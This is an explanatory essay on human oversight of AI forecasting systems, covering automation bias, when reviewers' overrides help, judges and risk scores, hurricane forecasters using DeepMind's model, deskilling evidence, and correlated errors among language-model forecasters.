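Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission, a distinction that *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work by Linda Skitka and colleagues. An analyst who approves a 12% forecast based on a misread question makes an error of commission, because she accepts a wrong answer without examining it. If the system also sends an alert whenever the risk of war with any neighbour passes 20%, an analyst who overlooks troops gathering on another border because no alert came makes an error of omission.

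Rosbach and colleagues measured errors of commission among 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates to consult. The AI made them more accurate overall, but they switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, but it made them larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

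People who judge the same image twice don't always give the same answer, so some of those switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. The measure also leaves out errors of omission, and cases where the expert and the AI were both wrong from the start.

A very reliable machine may be the hardest to oversee. An analyst who needs two hours to check a forecast and catches half of the errors will find one about every 20 hours if the system gets one answer in five wrong. If it gets one in 100 wrong, she will find one about every 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. Automation bias can begin when, after weeks of finding nothing, she sensibly saves time by checking faster, and she will then catch even fewer errors.

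Her employer may not notice. If the system is right 99% of the time, an analyst who approves everything will have a record of 99%, and one who catches half of the errors without spoiling any right answers will have 99.5%. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a formula for this problem, which also arises when job candidates may use AI in a test. If the AI alone succeeds with probability c and the person using it succeeds with probability P, the result contains only

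1 − c/P

as much information about her skill as it would if she couldn't fall back on the AI. For an analyst who raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, that is about 1/19. For one who raises it from 99% to 99.5%, it is about 1/200. An employer who keeps the AI's original answers can do better by looking only at the ones that were wrong, but with the better system there is just one of those in every hundred.

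### Help that doesn't expose mistakes

AI assistance can make people more accurate without making them much better at catching the AI's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had more than 420 people recruited online and the language model GPT-5-mini answer 1,886 questions on subjects such as science, facts, long reading passages and possible deception. Excluding one set of questions that were very easy for the model, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9%.

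The people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when the two disagreed would have given an accuracy of about 78%. The best method the researchers tried used the people's answers only when the model's confidence was low, and it reached 69.3%. It gained so little partly because the model's confidence predicted its mistakes poorly. On the deception questions, confidence did not distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones at all.

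Xu and colleagues then took questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On the 122 questions used for the comparison, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. On the 46 questions where the model's main answer was right, people improved by 17.4 percentage points, or about eight more right answers. On the 76 where it was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, or about four more right answers, which was not statistically significant.

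The researchers call this overreliance, but people did not get worse where the model was wrong. They may have improved a little, since the model's second answer was sometimes right. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain. Judging from the reported p-values, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the help worked equally well on both sets. Still, the researchers noticed that people tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was right, and used the suggestions as a shortcut on tedious questions. The questions were not forecasts, and the participants were not experts, so trained analysts might do better.

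In another test, the model broke each question into smaller parts and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped with the long reading passages, but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model might have people check the gardening advice but not whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously. A forecasting system that misinterpreted the minister's question could likewise give her analysts a careful list of checks for the wrong question.

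### Answering first and asking for reasons

One possible remedy is to have the analysts write down their own probability before they see the system's, though they may then cling to it. It also may not protect them from the AI's influence for long. The pathology experts had all given their own estimates in the first round, yet in the second, the AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own earlier one did. (A two-week gap isn't a fair test of the remedy, since they had probably forgotten many of their first answers.)

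Another approach is to have the system explain its answer. An explanation helps a checker if it contains something she can verify, such as a claim that a ceasefire expires in March. Otherwise it may only make the answer more persuasive, whether the answer is right or wrong, since even explanations with random content can raise trust. Xu and colleagues always gave explanations along with the two answers, so their results don't show the effect of the explanations alone.

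Ibrahim and colleagues describe systems that change their explanations according to the AI's confidence. The system explains only the top answer when confidence is high, and explains alternatives as well when confidence is low. This could direct a checker's effort to the doubtful cases, but only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On the deception questions, such a system would have pointed people to correct answers about as often as to incorrect ones.

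### When the checker disagrees

Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions in every 100. The AI will be right on 27 of those, or 79%, and the person on the other seven.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 questions | AI right | Person right | AI's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
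| 80% | 38 | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| 90% | 34 | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| 95% | 32 | 28.5 | 3.5 | 89% |
| 99% | 30.4 | 29.7 | 0.7 | 98% |

The person is right 70% of the time in every row. As the AI improves, she disagrees with it almost as often as before, but she is right in far fewer of those disagreements. In general, if the AI is right with probability a and the person with probability h, the odds that the AI is right when they disagree are

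[a/(1 − a)] / [h/(1 − h)].

With the 90% system, these odds are 27 to 7, or about 4 to 1. With the 99% system, they are about 42 to 1.

A reviewer who overrides the 90% system whenever she disagrees lowers its accuracy to her own 70%. One who never overrides it leaves the accuracy at 90% and might as well not be there. To be useful, she has to choose the right disagreements. If she corrects a share c of the seven AI errors and spoils a share f of the 27 right answers, the number of right answers per 100 changes by

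7c − 27f.

If she corrects half of the seven errors, she helps as long as she spoils fewer than 13% of the 27 right answers. With the 99% system, she does more harm than good if she spoils more than about 1.2% of the right answers.

Overriding the 99% system is therefore worthwhile only if, among the cases where she and the AI disagree, her reason turns up more than 42 times as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Proof that the system answered a different question could be that reliable, but a feeling that something looks odd is unlikely to be.

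The calculation also assumes that the person and the AI make unrelated mistakes. Even then, the person would also be wrong on three of the 90% system's ten errors, so no disagreement would reveal those three. Hard questions are often hard for both, which leaves fewer of the AI's errors that the person can correct. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, compared with about 16% if their mistakes had been unrelated.

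### Judges and risk scores

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees an algorithm's score for the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The score comes with a recommendation to release or detain, which the judge can override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied whether these overrides made decisions more accurate in a large mid-Atlantic city.

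This is hard to measure because a judge who detains more people will see less misconduct simply by leaving fewer people free to misbehave. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

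The judge detained some of those people, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The more lenient judges released many people whom stricter judges would have detained. The researchers used the behavior of those people to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below a given risk score had been released.

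On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The estimates depend on how the researchers filled in the missing outcomes, though the results were similar with several versions of that method and with different definitions of misconduct.

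The better judges were about as experienced as the others, and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated each group's decisions using only the recorded data. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, while the better judges did better than theirs, probably because they made good use of information outside the data.

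The weaker judges gave too much weight to things that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they also became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. The change had no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money. Unlike being upset about last week's case, learning that a defendant has no money for bail gives a judge relevant information that the algorithm doesn't have.

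Angelova and colleagues also describe studies from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. Many doctors who departed from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, did no better than if they had departed at random. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, possibly because they know more. Radiologists did not become more accurate on average when they saw an algorithm's predictions, unless they also had contextual information.

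More pressure doesn't seem to make judges better at checking an algorithm's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

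Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for instance, expect less blame for releasing someone on official advice. If the minister's analysts think this way, they will approve the 12% to protect their careers, whatever they believe about the war.

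### Forecasters who have seen the better forecast

Every six hours, specialists at the US National Hurricane Center forecast where each storm will go over the next five days and how strong it will be. They look at many computer models first, so when their official track differs from the best model's, they are in effect overriding that model.

Specialists who forecast hurricane tracks used to do this very well. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the official track forecasts in 2025 were more accurate than nearly every model, including blends of several models. The main exception was a new AI model from Google DeepMind, which was slightly more accurate than the official forecast for the first three days in the Atlantic, and more accurate two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. The specialists could see the DeepMind model's forecasts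 for most of that season, which may be one reason they beat the other models.

In 2026, the gap was larger. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, for the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones. The official five-day forecast in the Atlantic missed by an average of about 300 km in 2025, so a 30% improvement would be about 90 km. DeepMind's model only matched the official forecast on storm strength.

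DeepMind's model still had the more accurate track forecasts in both oceans in mid-October, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026). These figures are preliminary, and the Atlantic sample is small. *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, counts only ten named storms in the Atlantic, one of which became a hurricane.

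The center's forecasters use DeepMind's track as one input among several. In 2026, the center added the model to some of its "consensus aids", which combine the forecasts of several models, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Dan Brown, who heads the center's forecasting operations, said that an individual model's forecasts can change wildly from one run to the next. The specialists choose the models that best fit a storm, blend them, and also look at live aircraft and satellite data.

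Blending models makes sense if they make different mistakes. Wallace Hogsett, then the center's science officer, said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that AI and physics-based models make different mistakes. For storm strength in 2026, the most accurate forecasts came from a blend called HCCA, which weights models by their past performance and corrects their known biases. For tracks, DeepMind's model alone beat both HCCA and the official forecast. Hogsett also said that the official forecast was more skilful than any individual model, but the center's own results for 2025 already contradicted that for some track forecasts.

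The forecasters also give up some accuracy on purpose. Officials use the forecasts to decide on evacuations, and they can't easily order one, cancel it six hours later and order it again. The center therefore prefers to shift its track gradually. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track jumped back and forth before settling further east, while the official track moved east more steadily. DeepMind's tracks had much smaller errors over the whole storm, but Franklin thought the official forecast converged faster on where Lowell would pass Hawaii.

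Changing a forecast gradually improves accuracy when a model's jumps are mostly noise and reduces it when the jumps reflect real changes in the weather. The official tracks were less accurate overall in 2026, so the forecasters may have smoothed away some real changes. They may also have given too much weight to weaker models. The average errors can't show which mattered more.

Specialists have been especially good at forecasting rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (about 55 km/h) in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues scored forecasts by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases. From 2023 to 2025, the specialists' official forecasts scored higher than the models and caught more of the cases. DeepMind's model only came into use during the 2025 season, so these results don't show that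 specialists would beat it.

Correcting a model's known faults is easier, but it may not require a person for long. The European weather centre's AI model badly underestimated how strong storms would become, so a forecaster was right to ignore its wind speeds. In August 2026, the model's developers introduced a software correction that cut the error to a third when they tested it on the 2025 season.

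Undocumented faults are harder to spot. Franklin told reporters that DeepMind's model was "kind of a black box" and in some ways harder to use than the older ones, according to KION. A forecaster who understands the physics in a traditional model may see why it has gone wrong in a particular storm, but with an AI model she may know only that the track looks strange.

### Facts the machine doesn't have

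Overrides are most likely to help when they are based on a relevant fact that the machine doesn't have. The best evidence for this is the bail study, where the judges who beat the algorithm seem to have used such facts. Having extra information isn't enough, though, since the weaker judges in the study had it too and used it badly.

The fact usually has to be rare as well. If a kind of information matters in many cases, developers have a strong reason to add it to the system. Some hurricane models, for example, now take in the aircraft data that forecasters use. A forecaster who then adjusts the model's predicted track because of that data may be counting the evidence twice. Facts that are secret, or that come up once in several hundred cases, are likely to remain useful to a human checker for longer.

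The minister could therefore ask an analyst who wants to change the 12% forecast to name the fact behind the change and explain why the system couldn't have had it. If analysts have such a fact for about five questions in 100 but change 30 of the forecasts, most of their changes can't be based on one.

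## Do people lose the ability to forecast for themselves?

An analyst who knows a fact the system lacks needs forecasting skill to use it well, and she may lose that skill if the system makes most of the forecasts. Losing an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task is called deskilling. No long-run study of deskilling among forecasters seems to exist yet, so the evidence comes from other skills, mainly medical diagnosis, programming and board games.

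Losing the skill would matter even if the AI stayed more accurate than the person overseeing it. In the earlier example, where the person's typical error was 1.5 times the AI's, the best blend of their forecasts had 13% less error variance than the AI's forecasts alone. If lack of practice raised her typical error to twice the AI's, the best blend would have only 4% less.

### How forecasters learn

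People learn to forecast by committing to a probability, finding out how it scored and changing how they make the next one. An analyst who just reads the system's forecast hasn't made one of her own, so she can't learn from the outcome that she was wrong and has nothing to revise.

It is less clear how much practice alone adds. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed four years of forecasting tournaments funded by US intelligence agencies. They gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, which improved Brier scores by 6 to 12% in each year. People who made more forecasts per question were also more accurate in the first three years, but in the fourth the link was not statistically significant. The volunteers chose how often to forecast, so the keener ones may already have been better at it. Having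 competed in an earlier year made no significant difference to accuracy, but each year the project moved the top 2% of forecasters into a separate group, which would hide some of the benefit of experience.

If an hour of training helps that much, a ministry could probably restore some lost skill cheaply. But the same study suggests that analysts should worry about losing the habit of comparing an event with similar past ones to get a base rate, because trained forecasters were most accurate when they said they had done this. Language models do it well, so it may be one of the first steps that analysts hand over.

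### The hard cases that remain

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the underlying problem for people who run industrial processes. Once a machine controls the process, the operator has to watch it and, if it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what went wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, in as few actions as possible, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. But operators lose these skills when they don't use them. Designers also automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, so operators get the rare, difficult cases but lose the routine ones that used to provide practice.

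In the minister's case, the system would answer the ordinary questions about elections and border clashes. Her analysts would step in when the system failed, or when they had an intercept they couldn't send to a private company. An analyst in good practice might then raise a forecast from 12% to 20%, while one who hadn't made a forecast for two years might raise it to 60% and lower it again a week later, overshooting like Bainbridge's beginner.

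*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It recommends that organisations rotate overseers and help them keep up their skills. However, it is a position paper and relies partly on people's own reports of losing concentration.

Bainbridge's argument also depends on the machine being worse than people in the cases it leaves to them. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that losing a routine skill looks harmless if the AI is always available and reliable. If the minister's system also forecast better than a well-practised analyst in a crisis, it would matter little that her analysts were out of practice. Losing the skill is most dangerous on questions where the system is weak or can't have the facts.

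### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it for only some examinations. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the system (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

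Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to do the task without AI.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the drop, because the patients and the workload also differed between the two periods. More of the later patients were men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the centres were much busier. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from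 795 to 1,382. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking for growths, and a hurried doctor can miss them without having lost any skill.

The drop was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers, according to The Hospitalist. Chance could explain part of this, because a rate that is high by luck in one period will usually be lower in the next. The doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before (0.062 per examination before, 0.063 after).

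Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that their habits had changed instead. Zhou mentioned an earlier study in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI to mark something could presumably start searching properly again. An analyst who has stopped looking up base rates could also start again right away, but one who never learned how would have to learn first.

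Zhou called for prospective trials to check the result. In existing trials, doctors have found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that part of this gap might exist because using AI had made the doctors worse at working without it. Zhou thought this hard to support without checking each trial's design. Still, if a ministry's analysts got worse at forecasting, the system's lead over them would grow even if the system hadn't improved, and the ministry might mistake this for a reason to rely on it more.

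### Learning with an answer at hand

New analysts face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this risk in 52 programmers who were new to a library, a package of ready-made code. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library. The researchers gave a random half an AI assistant that could write the full solution, then tested everyone without AI.

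The group with the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than the group without it, which the researchers report as a 17% gap. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had run into and fixed more errors. An overseer needs this skill most, since she has to notice when the AI's work is wrong.

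How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four people who had it write all the code finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors took an average of 22 minutes and scored 65%. But people chose their own approach, so those seven may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

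A ministry that wants its analysts to practise without AI may find that some of them use it anyway. In the first pilot for this experiment, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it, and in the second, about a quarter still did after a clearer warning. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

Other studies of programmers have conflicting results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT scored 0.89 on a coding assessment, and those without it scored 0.69. But immediately afterwards, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. Forgetting a line of code is only weak evidence of not having learned to program. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who had used a code generator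 did no worse once they had to work without it.

Yao's own study covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for practice records that suggested it, with more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick rounds of debugging. Ordinary users whose records fit this pattern more closely improved slightly more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain. The study found no significant link among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Programmers who chose easier problems might leave similar records, so the study is only suggestive.

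Yao also describes evidence that some skills last. When a call centre's AI assistant stopped working, employees who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a control group when they later worked without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. AI may have helped some of them learn but replaced learning for others.

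*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the larger question remains open. Controlled experiments can measure learning but are small, while records of everyday AI use cover many people but show only what they produced with the AI's help. Similarly, if a ministry's analysts mostly approve the system's numbers, its forecasting records don't show how well they can forecast on their own.

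### Why did Go players get better?

People got better at the board game Go after machines overtook them. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used another superhuman program to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's best move.

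The quality of Go play had hardly changed in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the moves that took a game out of familiar sequences lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than familiar moves did. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.1 points, even though familiar moves had improved too.

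Players could have improved by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory wouldn't help. They removed the 40% of moves that matched the program's first choice, and the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line.

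The study had no control group of professionals without access to these programs, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. The researchers also judged play with a program similar to those the players had studied, and such a program could favour moves in its own style. But play improved suddenly after decades of little progress, so the programs are the most likely cause.

Go players get much better feedback than forecasters do. A player can have a program evaluate every move as soon as the game ends, so the first sixty moves give her feedback on about thirty of her own. The minister's analysts, who forecast five questions a year, would wait six years for thirty outcomes. Each outcome would also teach them less, because luck plays a larger part in it.

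The players also have to compete without the program, so copying its moves in training would help them little unless they understood when to use those moves. Yao makes a similar point about chess, where training with computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. The computer replaced the opponent, and the player still had to think for herself. An analyst who can always use the system has less reason to learn what it does.

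Finally, a Go player can investigate a surprising move by trying different replies and seeing how the program responds, until she understands the move. An analyst can question the system about its 12% forecast, but she can't play out the next six months repeatedly to test it. No experiment has varied these conditions among forecasters, so it isn't clear which condition matters most.

An accurate system could still supply some of the missing feedback. Suppose an event has a true chance of 30% and the system's forecasts typically miss the true chance by 10 percentage points. The outcome, counted as 0% or 100%, misses the true chance by about 46 points on the same measure. If the system isn't biased, an analyst can therefore learn about as much from comparing her forecast with the system's as she would from 21 outcomes of such events, and she can do it the same afternoon. But she would also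 learn the system's mistakes.

A ministry could also check whether its analysts were getting worse at forecasting. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose regular "AI-off" tests to measure how fast a person's unaided score changes, though they have tried this only in a simulation. If an analyst's typical miss grew from 15 to 20 percentage points, her expected Brier score would rise by only 0.0175, which would be hard to distinguish from luck with fewer than roughly a thousand questions in each test.

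### What people get from making the forecast

Even if analysts kept all their skill, a ministry that stopped making its own forecasts could lose what it learns by making them. Harford argues that the process of making a forecast is often valuable. A good scenario-planning exercise brings experts and decision makers together to think through possible futures in a structured way. In *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018), he adds from his own experience that people can find it safer to discuss what might happen than to argue about the present. If the minister and her analysts spent a morning working out how a war might start, they might notice that the reservists had no winter equipment, which she couldn't learn from a forecast of 12%.

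The main experimental evidence for a benefit of this kind comes from the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes. According to Harford, they recruited people for a forecasting tournament and randomly assigned some to a control group that made no forecasts. One question was whether President Trump would announce US withdrawal from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in his first 100 days. By the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies and were less inclined to assume the other side was full of extremists.

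Harford suggests that forecasting makes people notice how little they know. In related research, people who had to explain how a policy such as the US Affordable Care Act works became humbler and more moderate in their views about it. Forecasters also have to consider how an outcome they don't expect could happen.

The random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey of people who already like forecasting. But Good Judgment says the result applies to participants who "actively engaged" in forecasting. If the researchers left out people who lost interest, the remaining forecasters may have been more open-minded than the control group from the start. Participants also reported their own attitudes, and, as Harford acknowledges, moderate views aren't always correct. The experiment didn't include people who only read someone else's forecasts, so it can't show how much of the benefit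 they would miss.

### An assistant that wouldn't answer

One way to keep people thinking is to give them an assistant that withholds answers. In her forecasting pilot, Ming gave a separate group of 30 people a "Socratic" model, a small language model she had retuned to prompt users to reason instead of answering for them. Nine of the 30 (30%) reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of the 42 people (21%) who had ordinary models. Ming had predicted a difference in this direction, but one this large would occur by chance about four times in ten.

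The Socratic model's drawbacks were clearer. People who would probably have copied an ordinary model's answer had a Brier score of 14.9 with it (times 100; lower is better), about the same as people with no AI and worse than the 10.4 scored by people who copied ordinary models. Those who reasoned with the Socratic model still did well, at 4.2. Users disliked it, rating their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10. Ming measured their accuracy only while they had the model, so the pilot doesn't show whether anyone became a better forecaster.

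Yao describes an experiment that tested how well high-school students did in mathematics exams without AI after practising with it. A standard ChatGPT interface raised their practice grades by 48% but lowered their exam grades by 17%. A tutor that gave hints also raised practice grades but did not lower exam grades.

Ming's would-be copiers became less accurate because the forecasts they practised on were also the ones that counted. The minister could avoid this by having her analysts forecast some questions alone and then compare their numbers with the system's, while she used the system's forecast for the decision. This would take her analysts' time, but it wouldn't make the forecast she acts on less accurate.

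## Do AI forecasters make the same mistakes, and do people pick them up?

If the defence minister buys ten AI forecasts and all put the chance of war close to 12%, she will probably feel surer of that number. How much surer she should feel depends on whether the ten systems make different mistakes. The same applies to her analysts' forecasts, because analysts who consult the systems may pick up their mistakes.

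### What ten forecasts are worth

With ten forecasters, as with two, averaging helps only as far as their errors differ.

Suppose k forecasters are equally accurate and unbiased, with a typical error of s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The error of their average is the sum of their errors divided by k. The variance of that sum has k terms of s², one for each forecaster, and k(k − 1) terms of r·s², because each forecaster's error also combines with every other forecaster's. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

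s² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The average of n forecasters with unrelated errors would have a variance of s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

As k grows, n approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, a group of forecasters is never equivalent to more than two independent ones, however large it is.

| Error correlation | Three forecasters count as | Ten count as | Any number counts as at most |
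|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

Combining forecasts can add little accuracy when their errors are correlated. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the combined forecast of COVID-19 in the United States had 34% less error than the benchmark, while the best single model had 33% less. If the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated, the improvement would have been 97%. Many of the models were closely related, and within some families the errors had correlations above 0.95.

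### Three models that count as little more than one

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated between three language models from an earlier generation: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability for 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without searching the web or writing out its reasoning. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research that found a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors, but he didn't measure it on these questions.

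The formula counts three such models as equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters. Spiro's paper gives 1.3 for three models, but 1.3 is the limit that the formula approaches as the number of models grows.

The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78.

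Part of this correlation comes from surprises that affect every forecaster, so it doesn't by itself prove that the models share faults. The Metaculus crowd's score helps separate chance from avoidable error. The crowd scored 0.084 on the same questions, while the models scored 0.161 to 0.183 (lower is better). Even if the crowd's whole score came from chance, the models' remaining errors would still correlate at roughly 0.5. Some of that correlation may come from news that the crowd had and the models lacked.

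The correlation also doesn't measure any bias the models share. Their probabilities were, on average, 7, 12 and 14 percentage points too high. Averaging the three gives a forecast that is still 11 points too high, and adding a fourth model with the same bias wouldn't correct it.

These models were much simpler than the systems the minister would buy. If two systems search the web, their errors could become less alike if they find different articles, or more alike if they find the same ones.

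### Is agreement reassuring?

Models seem to make more similar errors on events after their training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested four Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on events from Polymarket. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 for events before the end of their training and 0.62 for later ones. On the later events, it was 0.75 between Claude models but 0.53 between a Claude and a Qwen model. The paper suggests that on unfamiliar questions the models all fall back on cautious forecasts near the base rate, so they all do badly when something unlikely happens. A minister should therefore get a second opinion from a system built on another company's model, though she shouldn't expect it to be independent.

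*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on a different task, deciding whether one statement follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. On the same measure, human judges were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. But the official answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so any mistake that most people made would have counted as correct.

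*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most extreme figure, based on daily advice about large American shares collected from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. When all three models advised either buying or selling a share, their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes them equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. This probably overstates how similar the models are, because the comparison leaves out days when any of them advised holding. That excludes many of the days when DeepSeek advised selling and another model didn't. DeepSeek advised selling 205 times and Claude only 20 times, yet in nearly all the cases compared, all three advised buying.

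Suppose three advisers each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. When all three agree, they are right 98.5% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. The person asking sees three matching answers either way. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which people often treated related signals as independent. The minister could make this mistake with her ten forecasts near 12%.

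### Why a less accurate model can help more

Suppose two models each have a typical error of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging their forecasts lowers the error variance by 10% compared with using one alone. Replacing the second model with one whose typical error is 1.1, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.4 with the first model's, increases that reduction to 23% compared with the first model alone, even though the new model is less accurate than the one it replaced.

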